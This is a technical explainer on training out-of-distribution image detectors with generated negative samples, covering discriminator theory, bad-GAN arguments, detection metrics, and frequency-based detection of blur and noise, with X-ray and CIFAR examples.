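# Training out-of-distribution detectors on generated images

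## What an out-of-distribution detector does and where generated images come in

An out-of-distribution detector is software that estimates whether an image comes from the same source as a given set of training images. Engineers usually place one in front of a classifier. The classifier receives only the images that pass, and the rest are discarded or sent to a person. Detectors are also used alone, for instance in factory inspection, where the goal is to find unusual images. One way to build a detector is to train a network to distinguish real images from generated ones, then run it on incoming images.

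Chest X-rays show why a classifier might need this kind of protection. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two standard classifiers on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford, and ran them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital system. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), one classifier's AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.810. AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.08 for the other classifier, and for both classifiers on a second condition. The classifiers' average confidence on the MIMIC-CXR cases they got wrong was still between 0.70 and 0.83, on a scale that presumably starts at 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. Recalibrating the confidence on Stanford data raised it on the wrong answers in all four combinations of classifier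 and condition.

The patients, the hospital and the labels changed along with the X-ray machine, so this isn't a clean test of a new machine. The Stanford test set also had only 202 images, and without a figure for confidence on wrong answers there, we can't tell whether confidence held steady or dropped a little. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, cite earlier work for the stronger claim that many wrong outputs at a new hospital look no less confident than correct ones. In their own results, confidence was slightly more informative than that claim suggests. Across three sites, the distance between a classifier's output and its decision threshold separated correct positive findings from false ones with an AUC of about 0.61 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. The thresholds transferred poorly between hospitals.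 One network found 42% of edema cases at the hospital where it was trained and under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford cases with an AUC above 0.82.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type, produce arbitrarily high confidence somewhere far from their training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often become less confident as inputs grow less like the training data, moving towards the best constant guess. Low confidence is therefore a usable warning on average, but an odd image can still get a highly confident prediction.

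The pixels of an X-ray often contain enough information to tell that it came from elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 images from one hospital and 8,386 of 8,388 from another. But they could train on X-rays from every hospital system in the study, whereas someone building a detector typically has images from only one.

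### What counts as a shift

Images from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and images from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). "Different" can mean several things. Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *DisCoPatch*, take ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the ID data and distinguish these cases:

- **Semantic shift** changes what the image shows. A photograph of bagpipes is an example, since ImageNet-1K has no bagpipe class.
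- **Domain shift** keeps the subject and changes the kind of picture, as with a hand-drawn sketch of a plane.
- **Covariate shift** keeps both and changes how someone captured or processed the image. Their example is a blurred photograph of a horse. A different X-ray machine or dose setting belongs here.

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift differently, as any change in the distribution of images, P(X), that leaves the relation between image and label, P(Y|X), unchanged. By that definition, the sketched plane is also a covariate shift, since it is still a plane.

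The more important disagreement is over whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that much of this field uses, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog. Its "full-spectrum" test includes such images on the ID side, so a detector that flags them scores lower. *COOkeD* (2025) takes the same position, arguing that the classifier should be able to handle these images. DisCoPatch counts corrupted photographs as OOD, so flagging them raises a detector's score.

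What the classifier can handle should settle it. If it reads blurred dogs correctly, flagging them throws away good images. For X-rays the case for flagging is better: Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *AdverX-Ray*, cite earlier work in which acquisition settings, device manufacturer and geography cost a chest X-ray classifier up to 6% of its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. (OpenOOD's formal definition is also less friendly to the blurry dog than its text. It calls a distribution OOD if nearly all of its images fall where the ID data has almost no probability, and a set of heavily blurred photographs could well qualify.)

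Benchmarks sort their semantic test sets by difficulty into near-OOD sets, whose content differs slightly from the training classes, and far-OOD sets, whose content differs strongly. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, OpenOOD's near-OOD sets contain other everyday objects, and its far-OOD sets include handwritten digits and textures. It is hard to say which new content is "near" ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so OpenOOD groups its ImageNet test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them.

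### Scoring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

A detector gives each image a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose that higher means "more like the training data", and that ten test images score as follows:

- ID: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40
- OOD: 0.85, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10

AUROC is another name for the AUC in the X-ray example. Here it is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. With five images of each kind, there are 25 pairs to compare. The ID images at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all five OOD images, those at 0.80 and 0.70 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than three. The ID image scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. Guessing would give 50%.

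*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. A lower FPR95 is better. With only five ID images, accepting four would be 80%, so the threshold must drop to 0.40 to accept the fifth. Two of the five OOD images, with scores of 0.85 and 0.50, also pass at that threshold, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

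The two measures can change by different amounts and can rank detectors differently. If the weakest ID image had scored 0.60 instead of 0.40, AUROC would rise from 84% to 88%, while FPR95 would halve to 20%. On NINCO, a near-OOD set for ImageNet, DisCoPatch has a slightly higher AUROC than the largest version of its rival NNGuide (94.3% against 93.7%) but a clearly worse FPR95 (39.0% against 28.9%). Checking both helps when picking a threshold.

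Some authors compute FPR95 the other way round. OpenOOD treats OOD images as the positive class, and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) counts false positives on ID images. Computed this way, FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. On the toy list, catching all five OOD images means flagging everything up to 0.85, including three ID images, so FPR95 is 60% instead of the 40% from the first method. AUROC is the same either way. The wording in DisCoPatch, "FPR when the TPR is equal to 95%", fits both definitions.

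### Where generated images come from, and why some are poor

A **generative adversarial network (GAN)** consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. The generator's early images are close to nonsense. Over many rounds they come to resemble the real ones, though they may never match them. *G2D* (Pourreza, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual problems: training can fail to converge, the generator's loss is a poor measure of image quality, and the generator may collapse into producing a few images over and over.

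A **variational autoencoder (VAE)** is trained to copy images. An encoder compresses an image x into a short code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an image x̂, called a reconstruction. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution. Because of that penalty, one can also draw a random code from that distribution and decode it to get a new image, called a generated sample.

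Reconstructions and generated samples both tend to be blurry, and Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, traces this to the squared error. Suppose the code doesn't record whether a pixel was black (0) or white (1), and the two are equally likely. Guessing black or white gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while guessing mid-grey gives 0.25, so training favours grey. Grey guesses along every edge make the picture blurry. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) adds that natural images have most of their power in broad, slowly varying patterns, so fine detail contributes little to the loss. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024), however, describes a model whose reconstructions are fairly clear but whose generated samples are blurry and unrealistic.

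A **diffusion model** learns to remove noise. In the standard recipe, which *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) sets out, a fixed forward process shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise at each step:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is fresh noise and β_t sets how much is added at step t. After enough steps, nothing of the original image remains. A network learns to reverse this process step by step, and running it from pure noise produces a new image. Diffusion images are usually sharp and cover the variety of the training data better than images from a GAN or a VAE, but sampling is much slower. Because the images are usually sharp, blur is unlikely to make them useful as negatives. They can still show the wrong content, and many current models take a text prompt, so a user can ask for something outside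 the training classes.

### Rejecting images that nobody has collected

If we had enough examples of everything a detector should reject, we could train an ordinary two-class classifier, much as Zech and colleagues did with their hospitals. But there is no limit to what a detector should reject. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call it intractable to model all possible unknown distributions. Sometimes there isn't even one relevant example. The AdverX-Ray team wanted to detect faults in an X-ray system but had no faulty images, so for their tests they X-rayed a clock at different doses and distances and used the changed settings as a stand-in for faults.

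Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- Post-hoc scores use an already trained classifier, for example its highest class probability or the distance between an image's features and those of the training classes.
- Outlier exposure trains the detector on a collected set of real outside images, in the hope that the lesson carries over to others.
- Likelihood methods fit a generative model to the ID data and flag images that it rates as improbable, although such models sometimes rate OOD images as more probable than ID ones.
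- Reconstruction methods flag images that an autoencoder copies badly.

Negative examples can also be generated. Pourreza and colleagues start from the idea that outliers are hard to model but easy to generate, since nearly any image from an untrained generator is an outlier. The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Train a generative model on ID images only.
2. Collect its output. Depending on the method this means reconstructions, random samples, or images from a generator that hasn't finished training.
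3. Train a classifier with the real images as one class and the generated images as the other. These generated images are the negative samples.
4. Run the classifier on new images and flag those that score below a threshold. Held-out ID images are enough to set it: take the score that 95% of them exceed.

G2D follows this recipe almost exactly, with a GAN for the first step and a separate classifier for the third. DisCoPatch and AdverX-Ray run the first three steps at once by training a VAE and a discriminator against each other. They then discard the VAE and keep the discriminator as the detector.

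None of the four steps uses an OOD image. This makes the method attractive, but it also gives reason to doubt that the detector will work on real OOD images. In step 3, the classifier learns to distinguish real images from one generator's output, and that generator's mistakes have no obvious connection to the way images from another hospital's X-ray machine differ from the ID data. For the detector to work, real OOD images must share the cue that distinguishes generated images, or the boundary around the ID data must be tight enough to exclude them anyway.

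## Why poor generated images can teach a useful boundary

Step 3 of the recipe trains a classifier on real and generated images. We could say exactly what that classifier would learn if it could represent any function and had unlimited training images. This ideal case shows why the generator's flaws matter and which OOD images the detector is likely to miss.

### What the ideal discriminator computes

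Write p_in(x) for the probability density of real images at x, p_neg(x) for the density of the negative samples, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. Discriminators usually minimise cross-entropy, a loss that charges −log D(x) for a real image and −log(1 − D(x)) for a negative. With equal numbers of each, the images at x contribute an average loss proportional to

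$$-p_{in}(x)\log D(x) - p_{neg}(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

The ideal discriminator can pick D(x) separately for every x, so we can minimise this one point at a time. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_in/D = p_neg/(1 − D), and so

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{in}(x)+p_{neg}(x)}$$

If a kind of image is three times as common among the real images as among the negatives, D is 3/4 for it. D depends only on the density ratio r = p_in/p_neg, since D = r/(r + 1). *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) calls this kind of classifier the most popular way to estimate such a ratio.

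*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, points out that the formula is undefined where both densities are zero. The discriminator gets no training images there, so in practice its output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

The balance of the training set matters less than one might expect. Using λ times as many negatives replaces p_neg with λp_neg, which changes every value of D but not the order of the images. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that two scores that put images in the same order have the same AUROC and FPR95.

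The detector's usefulness depends on where the negatives lie. If the generator is perfect, p_neg equals p_in, so D is 1/2 for every image and the detector is useless.

If the negatives lie far from the real images, p_neg is almost zero around the data, so D is close to 1 for the real images and for a wide margin around them. An ideal discriminator might still rank the images in that margin correctly, in which case a stricter threshold could exclude them. A trained network probably won't rank them correctly, because its loss is close to zero once it separates the distant negatives, and further training teaches it little about finer differences. For example, it can tell photographs from pure static just by checking whether neighbouring pixels have similar values.

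Static has the same density everywhere, so when the discriminator is trained against it, ranking images by D is the same as ranking them by p_in. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that flagging images with low likelihood, as the methods in the previous section do, is equivalent to training a discriminator against static. They take this as one reason likelihood does poorly on images, since telling photographs from static shouldn't teach a network much about other photographs.

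The discriminator also ignores any property that has the same distribution in both training sets. Suppose that an image has some content c and, independently, some amount of detail h, and that the negatives show the same content as the real images. Then p(c) cancels:

$$D = \frac{p(c)\,p_{in}(h)}{p(c)\,p_{in}(h)+p(c)\,p_{neg}(h)} = \frac{p_{in}(h)}{p_{in}(h)+p_{neg}(h)}$$

For a class that appears in neither set, p(c) is zero and the formula gives 0/0. But a network that has learned to rely only on detail will presumably still do so for such a class.

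Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example of this, although their negatives were real photographs. They trained a discriminator to tell CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, a large, varied photo collection. Its FPR95 was 0.00% on held-out OpenImages photographs, but 83.8% on CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but different classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, FPR95 was 96.5%, slightly worse than the 95% that guessing would give. Both CIFAR sets come from one larger collection of tiny photographs, so the discriminator may have learned how those photographs look after shrinking rather than what they show.

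### An example with one feature

DisCoPatch uses both a VAE's reconstructions and its generated samples as negatives. Caetano and colleagues argue that the reconstructions lack high-frequency content, so they teach the discriminator to reject images with too little of it, while the generated samples teach it to reject images with too much. A toy example shows why the discriminator might need both.

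Let a single number h measure the fine detail in an image, and let N(m, 1) be the bell curve centred on m with variance 1. Real images follow N(0, 1), reconstructions N(−2, 1) and generated samples N(2, 1). If we train against reconstructions alone, the ratio of the two bell curves simplifies and the ideal discriminator is

$$D(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2h-2}}$$

A typical real image has D(0) = 0.88, while a very noisy image, at h = 4, has D(4) = 0.99995. The discriminator rates the noisy image as more real because it learned only that more detail is better.

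Now add the generated samples as a third set, with the same weight as each of the others:

$$D(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2h-2}+e^{2h-2}}$$

This has a peak in the middle. D(0) is 0.79, D(−2) and D(2) are both 0.12, and D(4) is 0.002. (The equal weights match DisCoPatch, whose loss has one unweighted term for each kind of image. The formula printed for that loss isn't quite cross-entropy, although the text calls it that. The example assumes that the text is right.)

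A detector trained with only reconstructions as negatives gives higher scores to images with larger h, while one trained with both kinds of negative gives higher scores to images with h closer to zero. The table below covers three kinds of OOD image, with h drawn from N(−2, 1) for blurred images, N(4, 1) for noisy images, and N(0, 1) for images of an unknown class with ordinary detail.

| OOD images | AUROC, reconstructions only | AUROC, both | FPR95, reconstructions only | FPR95, both |
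| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred | 92% | 86% | 36% | 48% |
| Noisy | 0.2% | 99.5% | 100% | 2% |
| Unknown class | 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% |

The second kind of negative lets the detector catch noisy images but makes it somewhat worse at catching blurred ones. Unusually detailed real images now get low scores too, so the 5% of real images that we're willing to reject come from both ends of the bell curve, and the cut-off at the blurry end has to be more lenient. Someone who only expects blur would do better using only reconstructions as negatives.

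The detector rejects the noisy images at h = 4 more confidently than the generated samples, which centre on h = 2, because the ratio of generated to real images, e^(2h−2), keeps growing with h. The noisy images don't resemble the generated samples, but it can be enough for a negative sample to deviate from the real images in the same direction as the OOD images. This is the main reason to hope that a VAE's mistakes could teach a detector to reject images from a faulty X-ray machine.

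DisCoPatch's results fit this account. Its average AUROC is 98.8% on photographs with Gaussian blur and 99.8% on those with Gaussian noise. But Caetano and colleagues report no run with only one kind of negative, so we don't know whether each kind has the effect they attribute to it.

The last row of the table fits less well. A detector that measured only detail should do no better than guessing on unknown classes, but DisCoPatch reaches an AUROC of 95.8% on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set for ImageNet. Either its discriminator has learned something about content, or the photographs in SSB-hard differ from the ID data in more than their classes.

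### The case for a deliberately bad generator

The best-known argument for flawed samples comes from *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which studies the related problem of semi-supervised learning, where only a few training images have class labels. A popular approach gave the GAN's discriminator K + 1 outputs, one for each of the K classes and one for "fake". Researchers had been puzzled to find that GANs with better-looking images produced worse classifiers.

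Dai and colleagues explain this with two results, the first of which covers a perfect generator. Let q(x) be the probability that the discriminator gives to "fake". When generated and real images have the same distribution, the real-or-fake part of the training objective reduces to the average of log q(x) + log(1 − q(x)) over real images. This average is largest when q is 1/2 everywhere, as in the earlier D = 1/2 result without classes. A flexible enough network can reach that maximum no matter how it divides images among the K classes, so the generated images do not rule out any bad classifier.

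The second result describes a generator that does help. It concerns the feature space of the network's last layer, in which each class score is a linear function of the features and the score for "fake" is fixed at zero. Mark the region where each class is common, and assume that gaps separate these regions. A "complement generator" produces samples everywhere else within some bounded convex region that contains the data. The proof then goes by contradiction:

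1. Suppose that the network gives an image of class A a higher score for class B than for class A.
2. Draw a straight line in feature space from this image to a labelled image of class B. The score for B is positive at both ends, and because it is linear it must be positive all along the line.
3. The line crosses a gap between classes. Generated samples fill that gap, and training has pushed every class score there to zero or below.
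4. The score for B can't be both positive and not positive in the gap, so the network can't have made the mistake.

The bad samples thus force the boundaries between classes into the gaps. This argument is about telling known classes apart, and it doesn't cover images whose features lie outside the bounded region, where many OOD images may well fall. It also assumes that generated samples come close to every point of the complement.

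The experiments suggest that this last assumption matters. Dai and colleagues started from a GAN whose generator only has to match the average features of real images, and changed its training objective step by step. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, adding a term that makes the samples more varied cut the classification error from 6.83% to 4.63%. Another term, which makes the discriminator's predictions strongly favour one class, cut it to 4.25%. Penalising samples that look too much like real data then cut it only to 4.19%. The original generator's SVHN samples were already poor but lacked variety. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the original samples were often realistic, and the penalty seemed to help. Average errors on the test set fell from 85.0 to 79.5, but the error bars are about ten either way, so this is weak evidence.

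Kliger and Fleishman (2018), in *Novelty Detection with GAN*, carried the idea over to detecting unknown inputs. If we knew the density p_novel of the images to reject, the best possible test for a given false-alarm rate would be a threshold on p_in/p_novel. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Now suppose that a fraction π of the generator's output follows p_novel and the rest is indistinguishable from real images. The ideal discriminator then satisfies

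$$\frac{1-D(x)}{D(x)} = \pi\,\frac{p_{novel}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} + (1-\pi)$$

The right-hand side increases with p_novel/p_in, so the ranking is still optimal. A generator can therefore make many good images without harming the ideal detector, as long as the rest follow p_novel. *Semi-supervised Learning using Adversarial Training with Good and Bad Samples* (2019) uses the good images as extra labelled data and the bad ones to push the class boundaries into the gaps between classes.

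Kliger and Fleishman concede that nobody can build a generator for p_novel without knowing something about it. They instead use samples scattered in the sparse regions around the real data, because they consider random noise too inefficient in high dimensions.

### Whether samples can surround the data

The one-feature example was an easy case because images could go wrong in only two directions and the generated samples had as wide a spread as the real images. Suppose the generated samples still centre on 2 but have half the standard deviation. Then D(2) is 0.06, D(4) is 0.33 and D(5) is 0.99, so D again classifies very noisy images as real when they lie beyond the range of the generated samples. With thousands of pixels there are many more directions, and a generator may miss most of them.

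*Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty using two classes of points in a plane. Its "confident classifier" is trained to classify ID points and to give every class the same probability on negatives, so low confidence marks an OOD input. When 100 negatives were spread over a square of side 100, the classifier stayed confident well outside the ID data. Placing 100 negatives in a square of side 40 instead made it confident only on the ID data, even when it was tested across the larger square.

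Lee and colleagues expect that more negatives would also have fixed the larger square. Matching the smaller square's density would take 2.5², or about 6, times as many points. In ten dimensions it would take 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, times as many, and one of DisCoPatch's 64 × 64 colour patches has 12,288 dimensions. They therefore trained a GAN to make negatives close to the data, and assumed that the effect of a good boundary would carry over to everything further out.

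*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) argues that training a classifier to be unsure on negatives near the data usually won't keep it unsure far away. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line leading away from the data eventually enters its last region, where each class score changes at a constant rate and the class with the highest rate gains a growing lead. Suppose the scores of two classes start equal and grow by 1.1 and 1.0 per unit of distance. After 10 units the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. After 100 units the gap is 10 and the confidence exceeds 99.99%. Only an exact tie between the highest rates would prevent this, and negatives near the data do nothing to enforce a tie.

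Pixel values can't go to infinity, so the proof doesn't apply directly to images, as Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge. They instead tested the idea in two dimensions, with two round clusters of data, negatives just outside the clusters, and test points across a square of side 100. The confident classifier was highly confident about many test points far from either cluster. Changing the network's size gave similar results. Replacing ReLU with a function that levels off did too, though fewer points were affected.

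Their remedy is to add a "reject" class for the negatives. Some class will still score highest far from the data, but if that class is "reject", we want the classifier's confidence to grow. In the same test, it assigned the distant points to the reject class. They argue that whether "reject" scores highest in every direction depends on how well the negatives follow the edge of the data, and they don't guarantee that it will.

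A real-or-fake discriminator is a classifier of this kind, with one real class and one reject class, so it has the same weakness. In the one-feature example with reconstructions alone, D approaches 1 as detail increases, so the discriminator classifies highly detailed inputs as real. Adding a reject class solves the problem of equal probabilities, but not that of missing negatives.

The missing negatives were a problem even in two dimensions. Vernekar and colleagues trained Lee and colleagues' GAN together with its classifier from scratch. After much tuning, the GAN's samples lay close to the data but covered only part of the data's edge. Lee and colleagues' own demonstration looked better, but they had first trained the classifier on negatives near the data, so it had already learned the edge before the GAN was trained.

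Later that year Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, tried to cover the edge more systematically, with a VAE that also receives the class label. They made two kinds of negative:

- For images that leave the data's usual range of variation, they found the directions in which a real image moves when its code changes slightly, then stepped in a random direction perpendicular to all of them.
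- For images at the edge of that range, they drew codes from a surface that encloses 95% of the training codes for a class and decoded them.

With MNIST as the ID data and handwritten letters as the OOD data, the reject-class detector had an FPR95 of 1.6%, compared with 31.0% for the confident classifier. The two methods differ in both their negatives and how the classifier uses them, so we can't tell how much better coverage contributed. MNIST is also an easy case. Its images have 784 pixels and the VAE's codes had 8 numbers, which leaves at least 776 perpendicular directions at every image, far fewer than for large photographs. Each negative samples one random mixture of those directions.

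The benefit of a reject class depends on the negatives. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an ideal classifier trained to give negatives equal probabilities for every class also computes the density ratio, combined with its confidence about the class. When they trained both this kind of classifier and one with a reject class, using OpenImages as negatives, neither was consistently better. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the equal-probability version had an average FPR95 of 15.2%, against 16.5% for the best reject-class score. With CIFAR-100, the averages were 35.0% and 31.1%. Vernekar and colleagues also found no clear winner once they spread their negatives over the whole square. The reject class should matter most when all the negatives are close to the data, as a VAE's reconstructions are.

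The results of Bitterwolf and colleagues also suggest that combining the discriminator's score with an ordinary classifier's confidence can partly compensate for the directions that the negatives miss. For the discriminator that accepted 83.8% of CIFAR-100 images, adding a separately trained classifier cut this to 60.0%, about the same as the classifier alone. But with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the same combination raised the average FPR95 from 32.5% to 41.9%. Training the classifier and the discriminator as one network worked better, with an average FPR95 of 16.1% for CIFAR-10 and 33.1% for CIFAR-100.

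## What frequency content reveals and what generators get wrong

The one-feature example used a number h for the amount of fine detail in an image. The Fourier transform measures that detail scale by scale. It shows what blur or noise does to a photograph and how a generator's output differs from real images in ways the eye may miss.

### The spectrum of an image

Any greyscale image is a sum of striped wave patterns with different widths, directions and strengths. For an image I with H rows and W columns, the two-dimensional Fourier transform finds how much of each pattern the image contains. *FreqCross* (2025), which uses it to detect images made by Stable Diffusion 3.5, gives the formula

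$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{H-1}\sum_{y=0}^{W-1} I(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(ux/H+vy/W)}$$

The magnitude |F(u,v)| is the strength of the pattern that repeats u times down the image and v times across it. F(0,0) is the sum of all pixel values, so it depends only on the average brightness. Dividing u by H and v by W gives frequencies in cycles per pixel. The highest frequency in either direction is 0.5, where the pattern alternates between light and dark at every pixel.

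Two-dimensional spectra are hard to compare across thousands of images, so researchers often reduce each one to a curve by averaging the power, |F|², over all patterns with the same frequency, whatever their direction. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) averages the logarithm of the power and fits a straight line to the result for real images, so a generated image that lacks fine detail drops below the usual level. For photographs, *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) gives the approximate rule that strength falls with frequency f as f^(−α). If α is 1, patterns at 0.05 cycles per pixel are ten times as strong as those at 0.5 and have a hundred times the power. Averaging over directions can nearly erase a regular grid from the curve, because the grid occupies only a few points of the full spectrum.

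A simpler tool splits an image into two parts. A low-pass filter l, usually a Gaussian blur, keeps the coarse part x_L = l(x), and the fine part is whatever the blur removed, x_H = x − l(x). Take a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and a filter that gives each pixel half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's:

- x_L is 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1
- x_H is 0, 0, −0.25, 0.25, 0, 0

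The coarse part still has a dark side and a light side, while the fine part is zero except at the edge.

### What common corruptions change

Blur weakens high frequencies most. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel multiplies the amplitude of a pattern at frequency f by e^(−2π²f²), which is 0.82 at 0.1 cycles per pixel, 0.29 at 0.25 and 0.007 at 0.5. Sharpening amplifies high frequencies, which carry fine detail.

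Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel adds the same average power at every frequency. This makes little difference at low frequencies, where a photograph already has a lot of power, but at high frequencies the noise can easily have more power than the photograph. JPEG compression discards faint detail, but it also adds a grid to the spectrum because it works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*.

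Making an image brighter by adding a constant changes only F(0,0), as long as no pixel reaches pure white. Lowering the contrast multiplies each pixel's difference from the mean brightness m by a factor c < 1, which multiplies every value of F except F(0,0) by c. Most of the change in pixel values is at low frequencies, since most of the power is there, but the contrast of fine detail falls by the same factor.

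### Defining content and capture by frequency

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, turn the split into formal definitions of the two kinds of shift:

- Under **semantic shift**, the distribution of x_L changes, while the distribution of x_H given x_L stays roughly the same.
- Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of x_H given x_L changes, while the distribution of x_L stays roughly the same.

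The distribution of x_H given x_L describes the fine detail that usually accompanies a particular coarse picture. Added noise and slight blur both fit the second definition well, because they leave the coarse picture nearly intact but give it the wrong detail.

A change of contrast fits badly. The filter is linear and leaves constants alone, so the new image has

$$x'_L = m + c\,(x_L - m), \qquad x'_H = c\,x_H$$

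Lowering an image's contrast changes its coarse part, so it isn't a covariate shift by the definition, even though the image still shows the same thing. It would be a semantic shift if fine detail in the training images were always proportional to coarse contrast, because the detail would then look normal given the coarse picture and only the distribution of x_L would have changed. In practice, a camera's noise doesn't shrink in a low-contrast scene, whereas lowering the contrast afterwards shrinks the noise too. Both distributions therefore change, and neither definition applies.

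The definitions also have trouble with new content. A hairline fracture in an X-ray is a change of content, but most of it is in x_H. If an unknown object has a coarse shape that never occurs in the ID data, there is no ID distribution of detail given that shape to compare with. The definitions are more useful as a reason for modelling fine detail than as a way of sorting images. Viviers and colleagues don't strictly follow them either. They want a detector that reacts to changes in all frequency bands, and contrast is one of the corruptions they test.

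### Why likelihood catches noise and passes blur

Their detector, CovariateFlow, models the fine part of an image given the coarse part. It is a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that turns random numbers z from a bell curve into data. Invertibility makes it possible to compute the exact density of any input:

$$\log p(x_H\mid x_L) = \log p_Z(z) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(z,x_L)}{\partial z}\right|, \qquad x_H = f(z,x_L)$$

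The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around z. Viviers and colleagues chose a flow because it never shrinks the image, whereas an encoder acts as a low-pass filter and may lose the noise pattern they want to check. They split images with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is one pixel. The network is small, with 945,882 parameters, and trains only on clean images.

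The obvious OOD score is the likelihood, which flags an image if its density is low. The other two scores tested were the size of the gradient of the log density with respect to the image, termed "typicality", and a combination of this with the likelihood. The table gives AUROC for three corruptions of CIFAR-10, from the mildest severity to the strongest.

| Score | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Lower contrast |
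| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 100% to 100% | 42.1% to 4.4% | 31.2% to 0.5% |
| Gradient size | 7.0% to 0.1% | 56.1% to 89.5% | 63.3% to 91.1% |
| Combined | 99.5% to 99.8% | 50.1% to 89.4% | 55.3% to 95.9% |

An AUROC of 4.4% is much worse than guessing and means that a strongly blurred image almost always gets a higher likelihood than a clean one. GLOW, an older flow that models the whole image, had the same problem, so CovariateFlow's split isn't the cause.

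A rough calculation shows why blur and low contrast raise the likelihood a flow assigns to an image, while noise lowers it. Suppose the fine detail of an image consists of d numbers of typical size r, and the flow has learned to adapt to each image's r. The probability then spreads over a volume proportional to r^d. Density is probability per unit of volume, so the log density is about −d log r plus a constant. Halving r raises the log density by 0.69d, which is about 2,100 for a 32 × 32 colour image with 3,072 numbers. Doubling r lowers it by the same amount. Blur and low contrast reduce r, and noise increases it.

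The gradient's size, by contrast, is proportional to 1/r in this calculation, so it is large for smooth images and small for noisy ones, which matches the second row of the table.

The combined score, the Normalized Score Distance, measures how far an image is from the clean average in either direction. With L for the log density, T for the gradient size, and μ and σ for their means and standard deviations on clean images, it is

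$$\text{NSD}(x) = \left|\frac{L(x)-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{T(x)-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right|$$

In the rough calculation, both terms depend only on r, and the absolute values let the score detect blur as well as noise. Images with too little detail get high likelihoods, as if they were very normal, so a one-sided threshold on likelihood can't detect them.

With this score, CovariateFlow averages 74.9% AUROC over the 19 corruptions and five severities of CIFAR10-C, and 72.3% over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet200-C, which has 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. GLOW with the same score reaches 69.3% and 64.5%. CovariateFlow's AUROC ranges from about 65% at the mildest severity to about 80% at the strongest on both sets. Its FPR95 is still around 60% on both, which is too high for most uses.

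On ImageNet200-C, likelihood alone has an average AUROC of 25.5%. Flipping its sign, so that the detector flags images with high likelihood, would therefore give 74.5%, slightly better than the combined score. But choosing to flip it requires knowing in advance that most of the corruptions make images smoother, and the flipped detector would miss noisy images.
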